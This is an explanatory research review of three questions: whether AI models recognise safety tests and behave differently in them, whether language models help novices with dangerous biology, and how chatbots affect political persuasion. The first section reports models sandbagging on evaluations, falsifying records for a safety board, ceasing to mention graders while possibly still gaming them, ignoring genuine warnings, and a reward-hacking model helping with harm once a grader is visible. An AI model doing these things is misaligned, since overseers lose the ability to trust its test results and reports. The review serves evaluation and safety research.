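On every traditional test, including two that the table omits, GPT-5.2 correctly identified it as a test at least 98.9% of the time. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with a school assignment.

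A deployment simulation is itself a test, but GPT-5.2 mistook 95% of the simulated conversations for real ones. This is good evidence that replayed traffic is realistic, though the comparison was favourable because the researchers gave GPT-5.2 openings from its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, mistaking 5.4% of real conversations for tests would do little to protect users, because it could still misbehave in the other 94.6%. These figures are no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but it could recognise ordinary tests well enough to do so.

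### What models write about being tested

When asked, GPT-5.2 classed nearly every AIME problem as a test, but its reasoning while solving them showed metagaming only 1.5% of the time. Asking a model whether a task is a test shows what it can work out when prompted, which may be very different from what it considers while working.

The monitors have the opposite weakness, because a model can take account of a test without writing about it. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied metagaming in o3, an earlier OpenAI model, during a training phase that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. During this phase, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI was not training it on alignment tests. One plausible reason is that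 working out how a task is scored helps a model score well.

The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work. The researchers found this only by reading a great deal of its reasoning. A monitor that searched for the word "evaluation" would have missed these passages.

Safety training made the evidence harder to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, the share of samples in which it wrote about the grader (metagaming) fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to keep honest records or had learned to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account.

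The same doubt applies to a more recent result from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer of the tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned it less often.

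### From recognition to behaviour

More reasoning about oversight does not reliably produce better behaviour. In one of the o3 tests, the model filled in a private survey that would decide what powers it received in a later deployment. It then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse the upgrade if the answers seemed too power-seeking. As training went on, the model reasoned more about who might be checking, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start.

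In another test, the researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. Deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, rose from 1.7% of samples before safety training to 10.8% in the released model. In a reversed version of the test, a low score would block release. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training in the original version but not in the reversed one, so it depended on what the model stood to gain or lose.

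A model can also recognise a test but misjudge which behaviour the test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a test in which the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. A model may correctly identify this as an alignment test but conclude that it must follow every instruction to pass.

### Warnings in tests and in real work

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured the effect of such misjudgements by comparing tests with real work. They studied agents on long tasks that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and have to decide what to do about it. For each model they calculated

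gap = success rate in real use − success rate in the test

where success means responding properly to the warning. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the researchers chose cases that called for a similar decision to the one in the test.

The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points across the six models, according to the news site Infobae. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

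The models' success rate varied widely with what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 46.1% of test runs overall, compared with 61.3% of runs in which their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings and 22.8% of those in which it identified the aim as resisting prompt injection.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will obey them. Suppose an agent is tidying up a folder and finds a note saying that nobody may delete the files. If the note is a genuine warning, the agent should obey it, but if an attacker planted it, the agent should ignore it and carry on with the user's task. An agent that mistakes a test of respecting warnings for a test of resisting injection will therefore ignore the note, thinking that is the safe choice, and fail the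 test.

These percentages do not prove that the wrong guess caused the failure. Some warnings may have been clearer than others, making them easier both to obey and to recognise as the point of the test. A model might also ignore a warning and then call it an injection to justify doing so.

In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen varied what the model knew about the test. Telling the model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the right objective or a wrong one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

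This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behaviour, but it does not show how much of the gap those beliefs explain. Telling a model that the test is about respecting warnings is close to telling it to respect them, which would probably help in real work too. Misreading the test also cannot explain every failure, since the models still failed 39% of the time when they had identified the right objective.

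### Approximate matching and six models

The study's main weakness is that its test cases only roughly matched real ones. People who write tests tend to look for difficult cases. If the warnings in the test were vaguer than those in Codex users' files, or obeying them interfered more with the task, the models would have done worse in the test even if they never suspected they were being tested.

The real cases were unusual too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations, whereas the reasoning in the matched real cases mentioned a test at least 4.6% of the time. The two studies used different models and measures, but a gap that large may have another cause. Agents may mistake a warning that blocks their path for a test even in real use. If so, the same misreading affected some of the real cases as well as the test, and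 comparing the two understates its effect.

If each model were equally likely to do better or worse in the test, the chance of all six differing in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but all six were versions from one developer and took the same test, so a flaw in the test or the matching would have pushed them all the same way.

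Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and one unusual model can produce or hide one.

The test was still useful for comparing models. In *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, OpenAI says that models with better scores on the test tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between two versions of an agent, but not to estimate how many warnings either will ignore after release.

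### Why the bias can go either way

A test can overstate or understate harm, depending on what behaviour the model infers the test rewards. Suppose a model respects 70% of warnings in real use (an invented figure). The test will overstate harm if the model infers that it rewards ignoring warnings and so respects fewer of them, and understate harm if the model infers the opposite and respects more.

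| What the model takes the test to measure | Warnings respected | Share of runs in test A | Share of runs in test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting warnings | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Resisting prompt injection | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| No guess | 70% | 30% | 30% |

In test A, the model respects 77% of warnings (0.6 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.3 × 70%), so it looks safer than it is. In test B, it respects 42% and looks much more dangerous. The same model suspects a test equally often in both, so someone who knew only that it mentioned being tested in 70% of runs could not tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

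An experiment at Anthropic is a more extreme case of a test making a model look worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which had flaws that encouraged cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks but refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. But it did help when the researchers told it that its work would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

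A safety test with an obvious grader would therefore have greatly overstated how often Hacker Opus helped ordinary users do harm. It would also have revealed a real weakness, because a terrorist could add the same statement to a request.

Tests can also make a model look safer or less capable than it is. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe, and may also understand better how they are being monitored. A model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities because a person told it to, or of its own accord, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

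Anthropic presents sandbagging as something that could happen. The o3 results show that it does happen in at least one artificial setting, but in that test o3 was explicitly told the reward for a low score. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often models sandbag when nobody has told them what depends on their score.

Overstating harm can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. If a developer retrained the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study until they passed, the models might learn to respect warnings, or only to recognise that particular test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise a similar concern about training models to do better on tests made from misbehaviour caught in real use, since this may reward models for working out when someone is checking.

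OpenAI reported a more encouraging result in July 2026. After incidents with an agent it was using internally, it built tests from the failures and found that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But OpenAI was also rebuilding its monitoring and changing the model's training, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the tests.

### Making tests more realistic

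The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has begun building scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. Deployment simulation goes further by replaying real conversations, and this seems to work for ordinary chats.

Convincing tests are harder to build for agents, because the model that simulates their tools has to make up more of the responses the further an agent departs from what its predecessor did. The simulation is therefore likely to be least convincing when the new model behaves most differently from the old one. The simulator also has to reproduce failures such as dropped connections, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If every simulated tool worked perfectly, the model could spot the test more easily and would have fewer occasions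 to misbehave.

OpenAI warns that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models, including those used in deployment simulation, may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

Published figures on how often models mention being tested do not show a steady rise. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalls first seeing such remarks, unprompted, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later figures are 20.6% for o3 during training, 26.8% for GPT-5.2 on tests for scheming, 43% for the version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These come from different tests and monitors, and the most recent comparison shows a fall. OpenAI's warning deserves weight because the company can read its models'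 full reasoning, but these figures do not establish that the warning is correct.

Realistic details may not be enough in any case, because some situations are suspicious in themselves. Suppose a scenario in which an agent finds an unguarded password and a reason to misuse it appears in one test in 10 but only one real task in 100,000. Even if real tasks outnumber tests by 1,000 to 1, the odds that an agent in this situation is in a test are

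(1/10) / (1/100,000) × 1/1,000 = 10 to 1

More realistic fake files would not change those odds. Evaluators could lower the odds by using less dramatic temptations, or by including dramatic ones in a smaller share of tests, but they would then need many more runs to learn anything about the behaviour that worries them most.

Developers can also measure the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, and correct for it. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track this gap directly. So far the correction would be very imprecise, because if a new model respected 50% of warnings in their test, the gaps they found imply that it would respect anywhere from about 60% to 87% in real use. Developers also cannot measure the gap for behaviour too rare to appear in the logs, such as sabotage by a model that waits until it is confident nobody is checking. Anthropic plans to keep working to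 make its behavioural tests more realistic, and to maintain other lines of argument for safety alongside them.

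## Do language models help novices carry out dangerous biology?

Language models make novices much better at answering written questions about dangerous biology. In the largest hands-on laboratory trial, however, novices with models completed the work about as rarely as novices without them. That trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

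### Why an absence of attacks is weak evidence

It would be irresponsible to test whether language models help novices carry out dangerous biology by releasing a model, keeping records and correcting mistakes, as companies can with most products. The first clear confirmation might be an epidemic, and years without one would provide little reassurance because such epidemics are rare with or without AI.

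In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Suppose that one of these two figures is right and that three years pass without such an epidemic. The likelihood ratio is

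Λ = [(1 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.003)]³ ≈ 0.96

If both figures were equally likely to be correct at the start, the probability that the higher one is correct falls from 50% to 49%. It would take about 57 years without an epidemic to halve the odds that the higher figure is correct. If it were correct, the chance of at least one epidemic in that time would be 58%.

### A prediction that a trial can test

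Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure uplift in people's ability to cause harm as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. If nobody can do the task without AI but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny.

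One version of the prediction that a trial could disprove is that adults with almost no laboratory experience, given eight weeks, the internet and the best models of mid-2025, will complete the main steps of making a virus more often than similar adults with only the internet.

Even this covers only part of the path to harm, because an attacker would also need to want to cause an epidemic, obtain materials and equipment, and release something that spreads. Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that results on these substitutes don't always carry over to the real task. They suggest first checking that a substitute predicts performance on other, similar tasks.

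### Written questions

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about why an experiment has failed and how to fix it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, designed it to require practical experience that textbooks leave out. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. Recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities.

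Those scores measure models' knowledge. To test what novices can do with models, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of written problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where a comparison with experts was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

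*Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, gives the underlying accuracies as about 5% without models and 17% with them. The ratio is large partly because the starting point was low, and novices using models still got most answers wrong. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, much as in the trial of medical advice. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed.

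### Planning trials

Developers have also asked people to write plans for making or using a biological weapon and had experts grade them. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 this way with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND also found no significant difference in a trial that year, but its participants used public models, whose refusals hindered them.

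Later models helped more. In a trial that Anthropic described in March 2025, novices with a model wrote somewhat better plans, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later, Anthropic reported that people using its new model, Claude Opus 4, scored about 2.5 times as high as people using only the internet. The company could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help novices, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers did the same during 2025.

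These trials are weak evidence about attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise developers' uplift studies for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different for their results to be compared. A plan can also earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. People who score 2.5 times as high are therefore not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to succeed, and it is hard to know how they would do without testing them in a laboratory.

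### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies had involved about ten people at most or covered only short tasks. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned, 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet-only group.

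Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Both groups could use search engines, videos and textbooks. The model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard for success without knowing which group it came from.

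The researchers handled the usual problems of AI trials fairly well. They blocked language models on the internet-only group's devices, and only four people in that group later reported using any. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. But the researchers added GPT-5 after it came out about six weeks into the trial, so the result applies to a mixture of models.

Three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, and the researchers registered completion of all three as the primary outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

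| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### Four people against five

The percentages in the last row represent four people with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

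Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. The tasks were harder than their advisers and pilot tests had suggested. With the internet-only group succeeding 6.6% of the time, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12.3%. Detecting that increase reliably would take around 400 people per group.

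Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers running a safety trial should specify in advance how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data exclude it, rather than simply reporting a non-significant result as "no difference". Their example threshold is a fivefold increase, which this trial's interval excludes. The trial also excludes large absolute gains, since the observed counts are compatible with models changing the success rate by anywhere from about −10 to +7 percentage points. A doubling from a low base remains possible, and could matter a good deal if many people were trying.

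The results also depended heavily on a few unusually able people. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, about 1% of the internet-only group (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12), or one person, would have completed all three core tasks, but five did. Part of the difference comes from a rule that people had to grow cells before trying to produce the virus, but some participants were probably good at laboratory work. An average over 153 volunteers might not be very informative about how much models help such people, who are more relevant to the threat than the typical novice.

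### Combining evidence from all five tasks

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. The model assumes that AI has a similar, though not identical, effect on each task, so the many successes at growing cells help to estimate the effect on tasks that few people completed. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

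That is some evidence that the models helped a little. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and people in the model group were more likely to reach all but one of them. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the results for each step are not independent, because someone who gets far into a task counts at every step along the way. The researchers did not originally plan to estimate the 1.4 figure, and the assumption behind it may be wrong. Models seem to have helped with growing cells, where they could give step-by-step instructions, but not with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong answers.

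### Why strong written scores did not carry over

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and watching, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But growing cells also requires considerable manual skill, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

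The written tests may also have lacked construct validity, meaning that they didn't measure how useful a model is to a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

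Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that wrong answers had held novices back more than the trial's own analysis suggested. They studied the DNA task, which begins with choosing which pieces to join and by what method, a step people can do entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded at the whole task, which made poor hand skills seem like the main obstacle.

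But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong sets of pieces. According to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, about double the 21% that the original count implied. This may overstate how easy the bench work was, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Still, the higher rate suggests that a model with better answers could have helped quite a few more people.

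Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. But heavier users should have done better if poor use were the main problem, and Hong and colleagues found no sign of that for growing cells. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, thinks such trials might understate what a model can do in the world, because people take time to learn to use it and other companies take months to build tools around it.

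The setting could bias the result in the other direction too. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of a whole project. The virus they produced is simpler to make than influenza. But they had only 156 hours and nobody to ask for help, while a determined group could take a year.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a bench trial with 2026 models by early November 2026. The existing trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models during it. A proposal from METR is to run such trials about twice a year, separately from any product launch, and use them to check whether the quicker written tests are still informative.

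The limited evidence about 2026 models suggests that they would help novices more than earlier models did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and cope better with badly written questions. This evidence is about the models' output, so novices might still misunderstand better advice or carry it out clumsily. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who have doctorates. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable, and the trial involved only 33 people.

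Written tests are becoming more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because charts selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. This benchmark should better test whether a model can interpret a failed experiment, but a novice would still have to describe the failure to the model and repeat the experiment.

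### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year were conditional forecasts, meaning that experts estimated the risk assuming something else had happened. For the higher figure, they assumed that models had capabilities that included matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median estimate fell back to about 0.4% if developers also kept such models under their own control with strong protections against misuse, and companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

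These figures imply that AI could multiply the risk by five and that safeguards could remove most of the increase. They are the best available summary of what specialists believed in 2025, but nobody can check them against events. The calculation at the start of this section also applies to the forecasters. If the true risk were 0.3%, an expert who said 1.5% would probably look no less accurate for decades than a colleague who said 0.3%.

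In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues checked shorter-term forecasts by the same kinds of people against the results of the bench trial. Before those results came out, they surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Forecast of people completing all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
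|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters (median) | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The median forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though this could be chance because there were only 17 of them.

Respondents to the same survey also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

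By then, models had matched top teams of virologists on a written test. The first panel had put the risk at 1.5% under a condition that included this result, yet the second panel's median was no higher than the first panel's baseline. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members, the outcomes were not quite the same, and the original condition included other capabilities. Still, it suggests that people may give a capability more weight when they imagine it than once it exists. Some may also have decided in the meantime that the written test was a poor measure of danger.

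Conditional forecasts are more useful for deciding in advance how much a test result should matter. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of attack planning. The increase would mean about 10,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies around 2 million deaths per epidemic. All the forecasts behind these numbers were highly uncertain.

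Parry and colleagues asked their panel a similar question about a repeat of the bench trial with newer models. If 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, the panel's median forecast for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7%. The panel thought such a result unlikely, and expected about 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

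## Has AI swayed elections as persuasion experiments suggested it could?

There is no good evidence that AI has changed the result of an election, but a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In experiments, talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes typically moves people's opinions on political issues by around ten points out of 100, more than expert human persuaders manage. Most of that effect fades within months, and few voters seem to have such conversations outside experiments.

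### Predictions about 2024

In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections around the world, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan quote this warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They had predicted the opposite, because AI reduces the cost of producing false stories but not of spreading them.

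Other people worried more about AI's ability to persuade than about fake stories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

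A controlled experiment can test most of Altman's claim, because it is about a capability. The Forum's claim is about whole societies, and "could destabilize" doesn't specify how large the effect would be or when it would happen. A testable version of the Forum's claim is that AI will change a candidate's share of the vote in a national election by at least one percentage point, compared with the same campaign without AI.

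### Conversations about policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test of political persuasion by chatbots, with about 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

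The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points more than the control. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each voter, as many people had feared AI would do, added only about 0.4 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked much better, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

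Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring. In their American studies, conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, whereas in the British study a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But that message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, so much of the effect does not depend on conversation.

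Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was more than 10 points in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which most voters probably had less firm views than they had about Trump.

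These are points on a scale of support, not votes. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. A 3-point rise in average support could change hardly any votes or many, depending on how many people were undecided. Vargiu and Nai compare the result with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but the two figures are in different units.

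### AI against debaters and canvassers

Testing Altman's prediction about superhuman persuasion requires comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In three of the experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, except in the control group, which chatted with a model about something non-political.

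| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

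The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The result may therefore not apply to conversations on a doorstep or by telephone, where people don't have to type.

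In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The conversations therefore affected behaviour as well as questionnaire answers, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote.

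So Altman was right about the capability, at least for typed conversations with strangers.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the American candidate experiment, about a third remained.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, researchers again questioned 2,782 of their participants from the debater experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first.

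A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation is still remarkable. But a campaign that used chatbots in spring would lose most of the benefit by November. It would do better to hold the conversations in the last few days before the election, although voters are also hearing most from the other side then.

### Fakes in the 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid retribution from the government.

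They estimated that making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In the best-known American case, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary, a message an impersonator could have recorded.

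People also made many fakes without AI, by cutting a word out of a speech or slowing it down to make the speaker sound drunk. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content in its records of misinformation about the US election.

The review is good evidence that AI made little possible in 2024 that was impossible before, but weaker evidence of how much AI content there was. Like the incident databases, WIRED's list would miss a fake that fooled everyone. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. The review also did not measure whether any of the fakes changed votes, and a fake that costs $300 to make by hand could do damage whether or not it was made with AI.

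In a 2025 assessment, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay also concluded that fears about generative AI and elections had been overblown. The influence operations that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 gained little extra audience, which fits this view.

However, the argument from cost does not apply to conversations. At £30 an hour, the basic rate for the debaters in the 2026 experiments, a 14-minute conversation costs £7 in wages, so a million would cost £7 million. AI could hold them for far less. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. If that becomes common, evidence from the 2024 elections will be a poor guide to AI's effect on later ones.

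### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more visibly in the congressional elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May. By early September, it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). After the election, the group estimated that spending was at least $187 million, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans.

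TV Technology's *Study* gives a projection of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the 2026 cycle, and the $187 million is about 1.6% of that.

The claim that these advertisements did not sway voters rests on the opinions of political strategists and the defeat of many of the candidates. One Democratic strategist thought the advertisements were often too absurd to work. In one of them, Democrats in Greek armour hid inside a Trojan horse. A Republican strategist found none of them memorable. These are informed opinions, but strategists can't see how the same voters would have behaved without the advertisements.

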